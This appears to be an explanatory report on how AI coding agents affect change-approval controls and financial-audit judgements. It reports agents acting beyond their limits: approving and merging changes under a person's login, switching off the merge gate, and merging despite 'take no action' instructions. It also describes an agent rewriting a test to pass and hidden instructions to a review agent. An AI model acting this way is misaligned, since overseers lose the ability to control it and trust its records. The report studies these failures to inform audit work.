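Next, Manji searched more than 2,000 session transcripts for commands that approve or merge a pull request, and matched each command to the event that followed on the platform. He allowed up to ten minutes between a direct command and its event, and up to four hours for a script that waited for tests. He checked 30 randomly chosen matches by hand and found one error, a merge that he had attributed to the wrong agent command.

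From September 28 onwards, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests by the engineers. An agent session submitted every approval, usually through a script that approved only if all tests on the exact revision had passed. The same account made 317 of the 332 merges in that period, and Manji traced all but seven of these to agents or their scripts.

Combining these findings with the recomputed gate shows whose approval each of the 263 merges into the main branch depended on.

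| Account behind the only valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with agent markers on the change | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

In 71 merges (27 percent), an agent submitted the approval that allowed the merge. In 57 of these, an agent had also worked on the change. The platform recorded all 71 changes as one person's work, approved by another person.

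Manji says he made some of these 71 decisions himself and had a session pass on his approval. He left others to sessions with instructions to review the change adversarially, that is, to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which, so even he cannot now separate them.

The usual change test would not reveal any of this. A random sample of 25 from the 263 merges would include about seven of the 71 on average, and all seven would pass. The auditor would be most likely to discover the problem in the walkthrough, if someone asked the technical lead how he reviews a change and he mentioned the project-management session. Manji expects an auditor who reads only the records to think the approvals were his own. By October 16, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

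### What the records can establish

The transcripts add a good deal to the platform's records, but they do not reveal who accepted a change.

| Question | Platform records | Agent transcripts | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepared the change? | The account that opened the pull request | Whether an agent opened it | How much of the code an agent wrote |
| Who reviewed it? | The account, verdict and comments | The agent's own review | What any person read |
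| Who decided to accept it? | | | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Who submitted the approval? | The account, revision and time | Whether an agent submitted it | |
| Who merged it? | The account and time | Whether an agent or script merged it | On whose instruction |

Segregation of duties depends on the decision to accept a change (the third row). Bashi AI had no decision record, which is evidence of who made that decision rather than which account submitted the approval. Human teams rarely needed a separate decision record because the account's owner had normally made the decision.

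Claude Code also deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so an auditor who arrived in January would find little from before December. The study's transcripts came only from the lead's machine, so Manji could not check whether agents had also submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts. Humans may therefore not have approved all of the other 192 merges.

The history of the gate's settings was also incomplete. The platform showed the current settings, but Bashi AI's subscription did not include the audit log that would have shown past ones. Manji reconstructed the changes from the transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. An auditor who read the settings on October 16 would have found the gate properly configured, with no sign that anyone had ever switched it off.

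### Merges that escaped the gate

Someone had switched off the approval rule several times. Of the 59 merges in the transition period, 18 failed the recomputed check. Fourteen of them were approved only after the merge, and four were never approved. Most of the 18 took place during a security repair that the team had logged as an emergency. Scripts lifted the rule for administrators just before a merge and restored it immediately afterwards. On another occasion, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later.

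Agent sessions made every change to the gate in the transcripts. They could do this because the login they used for approvals also had administrator rights.

Four of the 18 failures also involved a script that checked a summary status instead of the required test and wrongly recorded the merges as having passed. In three cases the test had failed, and in the fourth no run had started before the merge. Enforcement was off at the time. If it had been on, the platform would have blocked all four merges.

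The gate also did not cover working branches. On October 14, an agent merged seven linked pull requests into such branches in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code of the next pull request, so six were merged with approvals for outdated revisions and before their tests had started. The team's rules allowed this. The combined change later passed the gate into the main branch with a new approval and a new test run, but the history still lists the seven merges under the technical lead's name, although an agent planned and carried them out.

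Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. The team later wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents, but 35 of them had no technical barrier to enforce them.

Manji argues that agents created no new kind of control failure, and his examples support this. People have long shared logins, suspended rules in emergencies and written faulty scripts. At Bashi AI, agents did these things routinely and very quickly, under a person's name.

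### What the reviewers read

The two engineers, E1 and E2, gave most of the approvals once the gate applied to everyone. Manji asked them separately how they reviewed agent-built pull requests. On a scale of one to five, E1 rated the statement that they had read and understood every changed line a three, and E2 rated it a four. E1 explained, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line." A diff shows the lines added and removed.

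E1 also used review agents, which read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review. E1 then checked the agents' findings, read the text that would appear under E1's name, and decided whether to approve. So agents contributed to some of the engineers' approvals too, but in these cases a person reports having made the decision. Someone who reviews changes by checking an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

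Neither engineer was sure whether a colleague or an agent had prepared the pull requests they reviewed. When asked if they knew, E1 answered two out of five and E2 answered three out of five.

E1 and E2 both thought their reviews had been most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code. E1 found a test that failed in three of five local runs even though the official run had passed, and the author's side fixed it before the merge. E2 mentioned trying boundary values. Both saw little value in just reading the changed lines or confirming what the automated tests had already shown. In the billing example, the arithmetic in the dozen changed lines was correct, but a reviewer who compared the new allocation with the accounting rule might well have caught the mistake.

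The gate also could not distinguish conditional approvals from ordinary ones. E1 approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix.

Repeat approvals are another example. From September 28, the platform dismissed 106 approvals because the code had changed after the review, and reviewers approved nearly all of the affected pull requests again. E1 said that when an update didn't alter the proposed change, approving it again took "close to zero effort". The approval that counts may therefore be the least careful one, and the reviewer may have done the real work for an earlier approval that was dismissed.

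### How far the case generalises

The Bashi AI study is the most detailed account here of how recorded approvals came about, but it covers one repository, three people and only two weeks of enforcement. Manji studied his own team. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. He also manages the two engineers who answered his questions, which may have made them less critical. Because the transcripts are confidential, outsiders cannot repeat the matching.

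The setting also differs from an audit of internal control over financial reporting. A SOC 2 audit of Bashi AI would concern the protection of its clients' documents, not the accuracy of its accounts, and no auditor had assessed the evidence when Manji wrote. The study therefore cannot show how an auditor would judge such approvals under SOX. The 27 percent figure is also of little use for estimating the share at other companies, because it depends on how one technical lead chose to divide his work. The problem could arise wherever agents use people's credentials, including at a listed company, though such a company may have stricter rules on shared accounts.

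Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using the lead's account. Manji planned to give the agents their own identities before the audit and to disclose in the company's system description the approvals they had submitted.

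## Does approval by a second AI agent count as independent review?

A second AI agent can catch many defects, but its approval is not independent in the way a second person's usually is. A second approver should have a separate identity and separate interests from the author, be competent to judge the change, and make different mistakes. Two agents may share a model, instructions, an operator or credentials, and sharing any of these weakens at least one of those qualities.

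| If the agents share | Identity | Interests | Competence | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Separate accounts are possible | The reviewer may favour its own work | Same gaps in knowledge | Overlap |
| Instructions | Separate accounts are possible | Both pursue the same goal | A wrong briefing misleads both | Overlap |
| An operator | One person controls both accounts | The operator's | Depends on the models | Overlap where the operator is wrong |
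| Credentials | Lost | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect |

Identity is the easiest of the four to check. If each agent has its own account, the log at least shows which agent approved the change. But an operator who writes the instructions for both agents can get almost any change approved, much as a developer with two accounts could. If the agents use a person's credentials, as at Bashi AI, the log does not show that an agent was involved.

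A human reviewer's separate interests are harder to replace with a second agent. A colleague who approves a bad change risks her reputation, so she has a reason to refuse it. An agent has no job to lose, and an operator with a deadline can tell both agents to get the change merged. Two people must both agree to collude, and either could report the other, but a person who operates both agents doesn't need anyone else's agreement. However, unlike a human reviewer, an agent does not get tired or fear a manager.

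Researchers have measured the other two elements, competence and differing errors.

### How many defects AI reviewers catch

Anthropic sells a system in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request, check each other's findings and post comments. The system does not approve pull requests, a decision the company describes as "still a human call". *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent with the system, and that engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the comments are useful, but they do not show how many bugs the agents missed.

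*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured missed bugs directly, using 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had a bug that people had confirmed and fixed, but the agents were not told that a bug was present. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9 percent of cases. A model from five months earlier did so in 47.7 percent.

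Detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 similar tasks from two private repositories at a large company. Only 23 percent of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. A company's billing code is probably more like the private repositories, because many of its rules come from contracts and accounting policy.

The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. In one task, every model endorsed a faulty condition because the code was described as correct in both a code comment and the pull request's description. A review agent that trusted the words "$240 off support" would make a similar mistake with the bundle discount.

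*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested approval decisions rather than comments. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 agent-written patches for Django, a web framework, and had to accept or reject each one. All the patches had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and checks. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests.

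| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Even in the best setting, the reviewers accepted almost half of the wrong patches. Across all settings, they accepted about 91 percent of the correct ones. In the benchmark's public results, about 17 percent of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter tests. At that rate, if a reviewer accepted 45 percent of wrong patches and 91 percent of correct ones, about 9 percent of the patches it approved would still be wrong.

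These error rates may be too high because, for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checked. However, two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review gate, so they had little reason to want a poor result.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A reviewer's overall accuracy does not determine how well it protects against a particular author. Suppose the author misses a defect with probability *p* and the reviewer misses it with probability *q*. If the two errors have correlation *r*, both miss the defect with probability

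*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the two errors, which equals their correlation multiplied by their standard deviations. The table uses *p* = *q* = 20 percent.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss the defect | Share of the author's misses that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.26 | 8% | 59% |
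| 0.36 | 10% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

In every row, the reviewer misses 20 percent of all defects. But at a correlation of 0.5, it catches only half as many of the defects the author missed as an independent reviewer would. A company that tests its review agent on a general collection of bugs could therefore overestimate how many of its authoring agent's missed defects the review agent will catch.

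In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same true and false claims. They tested 15 models with public parameters and read the verdicts from both the models' answers and their internal activity. In one of the internal measurements, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families.

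However, pairing models from different families made little difference to the number of shared mistakes. In the same measurement, both models in a pair accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims when the models were from the same family and 8.9 percent when they were from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Models varied so much in accuracy that accuracy mattered more than family.

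Choosing a more accurate reviewer can reduce joint misses more than choosing one whose misses are less correlated with the writing agent's. In the table, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from about 10 to 8 percent. By the formula, halving the reviewer's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to about 6 percent.

These models judged short claims, not code, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. Better models lower *p* and *q* but may raise *r*, so progress in AI may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In a small exploratory test,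 *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models also give some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

People's errors also overlap with agents' errors, though perhaps less. In the open-source benchmark that Yang and colleagues built, people had caught half of the bugs before the merge. The best agent caught 79.6 percent of the bugs people had caught and 64.2 percent of the bugs they had missed, so together they caught 82.1 percent and missed 17.9 percent. If their errors were independent, they would have missed 14 percent. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.17 between people's misses and the agent's. The tests differ too much for a strict comparison with 0.26, and the benchmark cannot include bugs that nobody found. Still, a person and an agent seem to complement each other fairly well.

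### Same model or different model?

Models tend to be lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated the same output as more correct and less harmful when it was presented as their own. The bias seemed stronger for poor work, where review matters most, and it persisted in models that reason before answering.

Review by the same model that wrote the code still catches many flaws. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven security flaws to the models that had written them. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable and missed the other 19 (21 percent). But the researchers had told them to look for security flaws, and a model asked for a general review might miss more.

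Using a different model as the reviewer can help or do harm, depending on how capable it is. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and submitted a final version.

| Writer | Passed without review | After Claude Opus 4.7's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
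|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts but made Claude's worse, repairing three faulty programs and breaking thirteen that had worked. A reviewer that could only approve or reject would not have broken those thirteen, although it might have rejected some of them.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared how many of 150 errors in 30 programs and documents different pairs of AI reviews found. The pair found 56.7 percent when the model that wrote the material reviewed it in a fresh session and another developer's top model also reviewed it. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain could come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. The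 study also needs repeating, because Song excluded one run of uncertain origin and has no raw outputs for the remaining same-model reviews.

The benchmark results of Yang and colleagues show no advantage from using different models as reviewers. One GPT model found 57 percent of the open-source bugs with a single review. Combining three of its reviews raised this to 61 percent, compared with 60 percent for combined reviews by three different models.

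Companies also need to know which model a review product runs, because two products can use the same one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot reviewed almost 96 percent of the AI-reviewed pull requests it had written, whereas other products did nearly all the AI reviews of pull requests written with Claude Code and Cursor. But they classified products rather than models, so some of those other products may have used the same model that wrote the code.

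### How closely people review agents' code

An agent's review should be compared with the reviews people actually give. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only by agents, and 16 percent had some human participation. The researchers counted a silent approval as no review, so people may have read more of the pull requests than these figures suggest.

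AI authorship may not be the reason for the low figure. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of people's. But about 26 percent of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 percent on people's.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026. That was roughly the same as the share for pull requests written by people.

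However, the developer who had invoked the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1 percent of the agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for people's pull requests was 21.5 percent. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. For segregation of duties, it seems safer to count the developer as an author, because they asked for the change and directed the work.

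People who run many agents get the least review from others. In the AI research repositories that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no detected AI use, but under 30 percent of those from people running many agents. The rate for other AI users was typically about 8 percentage points lower than for pull requests with no detected AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor.

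When people do review agents' code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. These studies mainly cover public repositories, so the rates could be quite different for a listed company's billing code.

### The case for ending human review

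In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the required reviewers of most changes. In his view, agents can now serve every purpose of review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge, at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on reviews, and agents produce code faster than people can read it.

He also thinks it is a mistake to keep people as reviewers of agents' code. The code looks plausible, the tests pass and careful reading takes too long, so reviewers approve changes without real scrutiny, and the company gets the delay of human review without the assurance. Many developers say they review this way, but that is also an argument for giving reviewers fewer and more important changes.

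The evidence that agents are good enough is weaker. Monperrus points out that agents solve more than 80 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, but a patch can pass the benchmark's tests and still be incorrect. Shen and colleagues looked at 14,446 patches that passed the tests in the benchmark's human-screened version and found that 18.6 percent failed stricter tests.

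Monperrus accepts that authoring and review agents may share blind spots. To reduce missed defects, he proposes requiring several agents, possibly based on different models, to all agree before a merge. The measurements of mixed models suggest this would help somewhat but leave many shared errors. He also warns that an author could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment, a problem nobody has fully solved. For a financial auditor this is a fraud risk, because a dishonest developer could use hidden instructions to get a change approved without a second person's help.

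Yang and colleagues are more cautious. They consider review without a human justified only for narrow changes of little consequence, and want an accountable person to make the final decision on the rest. But Monperrus also reserves human approval for high-risk changes and "regulated code paths where a named human must bear legal accountability". Code that calculates a listed company's revenue could plausibly qualify, although the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not require a named reviewer for each change.

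They disagree mostly about how many changes are routine. Monperrus counts incremental features as routine, and the change to the bundle discount would look like one. It could reach a person only if somebody first recognised it as an accounting decision.

### An automated control or a person's tool?

An auditor would start with the company's description of the control. If the description requires a second person to approve every change, an agent's approval is a deviation, however good the agent is. The company could rewrite the description, but the auditor would then have to judge whether the new control is well designed.

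AS 2201 does not mention AI agents, so any application of it to them is inference. The table separates the two.

| What the PCAOB has said in AS 2201 | Inference for a review agent |
|---|---|
| Auditors assess whether the person performing a control has the necessary authority and competence. | A control that depends on a person's judgement still needs a person. |
| Management and other personnel carry out internal control over financial reporting. | People remain responsible for the process but need not perform every step, since the standard accepts automated controls. |
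| The significance of the judgements involved affects a control's risk. | A review agent needs more evidence than a program that adds up totals. |
| Auditors cannot infer that a control works because their other tests found no misstatements. | A low rate of reverted changes does not prove that the agent's reviews work. |

One possible interpretation is that the agent is a tool. A person reads its findings and decides whether to accept the change, so the control is manual. The person needs the authority and competence to disagree with the agent, and the company needs evidence that the person made the decision. The company also needs some assurance that the findings are reliable, especially if the person reads little else. Anthropic's commenting system fits this interpretation well.

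Treating the approving agent as a person's tool fails if nobody looks at the change before the merge. Calling it the tool of the administrator who turned on its approvals doesn't solve this, because that administrator decided how the gate should work, not whether a discount belongs to the terminal or to the support.

The alternative is to treat the agent as an automated control. The company would then have to specify which defects the agent must catch, show that it catches them, and control changes to its model, instructions and permissions. Testing an automated control only once, as is customary, assumes that the program does the same thing every time, and a review agent may not. Each pull request is a new case for the agent, and Yang and colleagues say that agents behave somewhat randomly and are sensitive to changes in their set-up.

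One successful test would therefore prove little. The auditor would need an error rate measured over many changes, including some with known defects, and would have to judge whether it is low enough. If the agent accepted 45 percent of wrong changes, as in the best result for Django, relying on it as the only safeguard for revenue code would be hard to defend.

Treating the agent's review as an automated control is also circular. Automated controls normally rely on change-management controls, but here the review agent is the change-management control. If its instructions are stored in the repository it reviews, it can approve changes to them.

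Suppose an authoring agent proposes adding a line to the review agent's instructions that tells it to treat discount changes as low-risk if the totals still add up. The edit looks reasonable, so the review agent approves it. Then the change that moves the whole discount onto support comes up for review. The totals add up, so the review agent approves that too. The log shows two approved changes, but the auditor cannot treat the first approval as evidence that the control was still sound for the second change.

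A company whose reviewers are people has a milder version of this problem. Its reviewers can approve changes to the merge gate, but a pull request can't change a colleague's judgement. To solve the problem for an AI reviewer, someone or something that the agent cannot influence has to approve changes to the agent itself. A person could do this without reviewing every change to the code.

If an outside vendor runs the reviewing agent's model, the vendor may replace it without a pull request at the company, so the company's own approval process would not cover the change. The company would have to know which version it is using and test a new one before relying on it. Otherwise, an auditor who tested the agent in September could not assume that the same model was reviewing changes in December.

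## Which control deficiencies arise, and how severe are they?

AI agents can cause or worsen at least nine kinds of control deficiency in software changes. Most are design flaws, and testing the usual sample of past changes would reveal few of them. Their severity depends on which financial accounts the code affects and what other controls are in place. A flaw that hardly matters in a staff phone directory could be a material weakness in a billing system.

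### Deficiencies of design and of operation

A control deficiency is a flaw that keeps staff, in the normal course of their work, from preventing or detecting misstatements in time. The PCAOB's AS 2201 separates design deficiencies from operating deficiencies. A design deficiency exists when a necessary control is missing, or when a control would not meet its objective even if everyone followed it. An operating deficiency exists when a well-designed control does not work as designed, or when the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence.

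Auditors also grade deficiencies by severity, and the grade determines who hears about them.

| Grade | Definition | Whom the auditor tells |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | Any flaw of design or operation | Management, in writing |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee as well, in writing |
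| Material weakness | Leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go unprevented or undetected | Management and the audit committee in writing, and investors through an adverse opinion |

The PCAOB takes the meaning of "reasonable possibility" from an accounting standard on uncertain losses, in which an event is reasonably possible if its chance is more than remote. An auditor can therefore report a material weakness without believing that a misstatement is likely.

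Auditors must evaluate every deficiency they find, but they need not search for deficiencies less severe than a material weakness. A favourable opinion on ICFR therefore does not mean that the company's use of agents caused no deficiencies.

### Nine deficiencies that agents can cause

This classification is an inference from the definitions in AS 2201.

| Deficiency | Usual type | Where an auditor would find it |
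|---|---|---|
| One identity writes and approves a change | Design | The approval log, or a list of who operates each account |
| The platform records an agent's approval as a person's | Either | Walkthrough questions and agent transcripts |
| An agent writes the tests that admit its own change | Design | Edits to test files in the same pull request |
| An agent can alter the merge gate | Design | The list of accounts with administrator rights |
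| An approval covers an earlier revision | Design | The revision identifiers of the approval and the merge |
| A route to production lies outside the gate | Design | Deployments without a matching merge |
| The review agent's model or instructions change untracked | Design | Missing records of which version reviewed a change |
| A person approves without the time or knowledge to judge | Operation | Interviews, workloads and approval times |
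| Emergency procedures become routine | Operation | The share of changes that take the emergency route |

When one identity writes and approves a change, the change has no second approver. An auditor would spot this at once if both steps came from the same account. More often, a developer might write the code through an agent's account and approve it from their own. The log then contains two names, so the auditor has to find out who operates each account.

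When an agent uses a person's login, as at Bashi AI, the platform records the agent's approval as that person's. If company policy requires a person to decide, and an agent decided instead, the control did not operate as designed. If the company never arranged for anyone to record the decision, the control's design is also deficient. The auditor does not have to prove that an agent made the decision. According to the PCAOB, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than that it is effective. Poor documentation is already common. Deloitte found a documentation component in 98 percent of the material weaknesses that companies disclosed over a 12-month period.

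Passing tests can also be misleading. Suppose the company that sells card terminals promises every customer a 2 percent rebate, which it pays the following April. Under US accounting rules, it normally has to deduct the expected rebate from revenue when it makes the sale. Someone asks an authoring agent to simplify the billing code, and the agent removes the deduction because no invoice depends on it. One test then fails because it checks for $98 of revenue from a $100 sale. The agent changes the $98 to $100, and the test passes.

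An auditor who sampled this change would find a request, a successful test and perhaps an approval. The edit to the test is visible in the pull request, so a careful reviewer could object. The design is deficient if the company counts the passing test as independent evidence but lets the author decide what the test should expect. Old records may not be enough to establish whether a test was independent, because, as Manji points out, the platform's record of a passed check does not show what the check contained at the time.

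### Gates that do not hold

An agent that can alter the merge gate creates a deficiency even if it never does so. The auditor identifies which accounts can both submit changes and administer the gate's rules, and which of those accounts agents can use. Checking the settings on the day of the audit is not enough, because correct settings do not show whether an agent can change them.

Approvals of earlier revisions are easier to find, because the auditor can compare the approved revision with the merged one. The deficiency is in design if the gate accepts outdated approvals, and in operation if the rule is sound but somebody suspended it for a particular merge.

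A route outside the gate matters when code or data can reach production without passing through the gate later. For example, an agent asked to correct a wrong invoice might edit the billing database directly if its credentials allow that. Merges between working branches do not weaken the control if the combined change still needs approval before release. Auditors also find such routes in systems that may not involve agents. The Florida Auditor General's *Florida Accounting Information Resource Subsystem (FLAIR) and Selected Information Technology General Controls* (2026) called for better controls to prevent changes to the state's accounting system from bypassing change management.

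If nobody tracks the review agent's model and instructions, the auditor cannot tell which version reviewed a given change. This is a serious gap if the agent's approval alone is enough to let a change through, and a smaller one if a competent person also reads the code.

### Reviewers without time and emergencies without end

AS 2201 treats a lack of competence as a deficiency in operation. It doesn't mention a lack of time, but a reviewer who doesn't have time to read the changes is not performing the control as designed. If a company assigns 200 changes a day to one reviewer, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. That is arguably a deficiency in design, because no reviewer could do the review in that time.

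Approval times can suggest a problem but not prove one. At Bashi AI, one engineer approved eight linked pull requests within ten minutes and attached a written review of at least 459 characters to each. An auditor would have to ask whether the engineer had read the code beforehand and whether review agents had drafted the text.

Ordinary approval is a preventive control because it comes before a change goes live. Under emergency procedures, approval comes the next morning, which makes it a detective control that looks for errors that have already occurred. A day's delay may matter little for a billing change early in the month, because finance has not yet closed the accounts. The arrangement becomes deficient when staff use it for ordinary work, or when reviewers approve whatever is already live because reversing it would be awkward.

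An auditor would compare the number of emergency changes with the number of real emergencies and check whether the changes were approved afterward. Manji expects auditors to distinguish late approval under a recorded emergency procedure from no approval.

### How auditors judge severity

A deficiency's severity depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one occurred. According to Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, SEC staff have made the same point to companies. A company therefore cannot excuse an open merge gate by showing that every change merged through it was harmless.

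When judging how likely a deficiency is to result in a misstatement, the auditor considers factors such as the account's exposure to fraud, how much judgement the amount requires and how the control interacts with others. The likelihood is higher for code that allocates discounts, because somebody has to use judgement to interpret evidence about prices. The PCAOB does not require the auditor to express the likelihood as a percentage.

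To judge how large a misstatement could be, the auditor considers the amounts and the volume of transactions exposed to the deficiency, including the volume expected in future periods. An account can generally be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, but an understatement could be larger. Small misstatements are often more probable than large ones. If $400 million passes through the billing code, the auditor has to consider errors of many sizes, including errors that have not occurred.

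An actual error is still strong evidence. If the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's own controls would have missed, the PCAOB counts this as an indicator of a material weakness. Other indicators are:

- fraud of any size by senior management
- a restatement to correct a material misstatement
- ineffective oversight by the audit committee.

The auditor must also consider whether the deficiency might prevent prudent officials, conducting their own affairs, from being reasonably sure that the company records its transactions properly. If it might, that is another indicator of a material weakness. A complete approval log might well not reassure a finance chief who learned that agents had approved revenue code under a manager's name.

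### An $8 million error and a comparison that misses it

Suppose the terminal company has $400 million of revenue a year, and its auditor sets materiality, roughly the size at which an error would matter to a reasonable investor, at $5 million. The change that removes the rebate deduction goes live on January 1 and makes revenue 2 percent too high. The overstatement grows by about $0.67 million a month, passes $5 million in mid-August, and reaches $8 million by the end of December.

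Each month, Finance compares revenue with the figure it expects based on deliveries, prices and rebate terms. This comparison could be a compensating control for the weak approval step. But under PCAOB standards, a compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. The precision of this comparison depends on how large a difference must be before anyone investigates.

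| Finance investigates monthly differences above | Effect on the rebate error | Largest steady error that could pass all year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.0 million | Missed every month | $12 million |
| $0.5 million | Caught in the first month | $6 million |
| $0.4 million | Caught in the first month | $4.8 million |

With a threshold of $1 million, finance could perform every comparison correctly and never see the error. Monthly errors below that threshold could still add up to more than the materiality level of $5 million.

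A threshold of $0.5 million catches this error, but not every material one. An overstatement of $0.49 million a month would stay below it and reach about $5.9 million in a year. To keep a steady error below $5 million a year, finance would need a monthly threshold of about $0.42 million. It could also compare year-to-date totals, and a $1 million threshold on those would catch the rebate error in the second month.

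The comparison also needs a reliable expected figure. If finance compares each month only with the month before, the rebate error causes a difference in January and none afterwards. If the expected figure comes from the faulty billing program, both figures contain the same error and finance sees no difference.

A threshold of $0.5 million is low, only 1.5 percent of revenue in an average $33 million month. If sales often differ from expectations by more than that, staff will investigate many harmless differences and may eventually dismiss one caused by a real error. Even this threshold could miss the error if actual sales happened to fall $0.3 million short of expectations, because the visible difference would shrink from $0.67 million to $0.37 million.

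Even a precise comparison does not fix the approval step, but it may keep the deficiency from being a material weakness if the auditor tests the comparison and finds that it works. The flaw in the approval step could still be a significant deficiency.

### From the merge gate to the accounts

Auditors rarely judge a weak merge gate by itself because, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs explains, IT general controls do not directly prevent or detect misstatements.

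The auditor therefore follows the weakness to the accounts in three steps:

1. List the programs and automated controls that the gate is supposed to protect, such as the rebate deduction and the check that allocated amounts add up to the contract price.
2. Ask whether someone could use the gap to change them or stop them from working.
3. Estimate the misstatement that could follow, and look for another control that would catch it.

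The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether controls depend on one another, though it does not prescribe this sequence for code. The severity of the same gap can vary with what the repository holds. If it holds only invoice layouts, a material misstatement may be a remote possibility, but if it holds the revenue calculation and the checks on it, one unapproved change could disable both. A compensating control whose code is in the same repository may have the same weakness.

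Severity depends partly on what someone could have changed, so a file history that shows no changes to the totals check is not enough to determine it.

### When small deficiencies add up

The auditor must also evaluate deficiencies in combination. The PCAOB notes that several deficiencies affecting the same account increase the likelihood of a misstatement and may together be a material weakness, even if each is less severe alone. Auditors group deficiencies by account, assertion and component of internal control.

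At the terminal company, an agent might be able to edit the expected results of tests, while a busy reviewer approves most billing changes without reading them and finance uses a $1 million threshold. Together, these flaws let the $8 million error through. Management might call each one minor because another control backs it up, but that control is also deficient.

Individually small deficiencies need to be assessed together, because even unrelated ones add up. If three independent deficiencies each had a 5 percent chance of letting a material error through during the year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

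Deloitte reports that SEC staff have sent follow-up questions to companies that disclosed numerous deficiencies but no material weakness, asking how they had judged the deficiencies' combined severity.

### What companies have disclosed

KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) cites a study of filings up to 2022 by the data firm Ideagen Audit Analytics, in which IT problems became the most common issue in adverse opinions for the first time. Deloitte found that 61 percent of companies that disclosed material weaknesses over a 12-month period had weaknesses with a technology component. In a later review of disclosures, KPMG found that most of the IT problems concerned user access, such as inappropriate rights and accounts still open after people had left. The review also found problems with change management.

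WideOpenWest, a US cable company, disclosed a problem similar to the one in the billing example. In an amended report for the first quarter of 2024, it said that it had not designed and maintained effective IT general controls over certain systems used to recognise subscription revenue. Its review controls were also ineffective, so if those reviews covered the same revenue, they could not have compensated for the weak IT controls.

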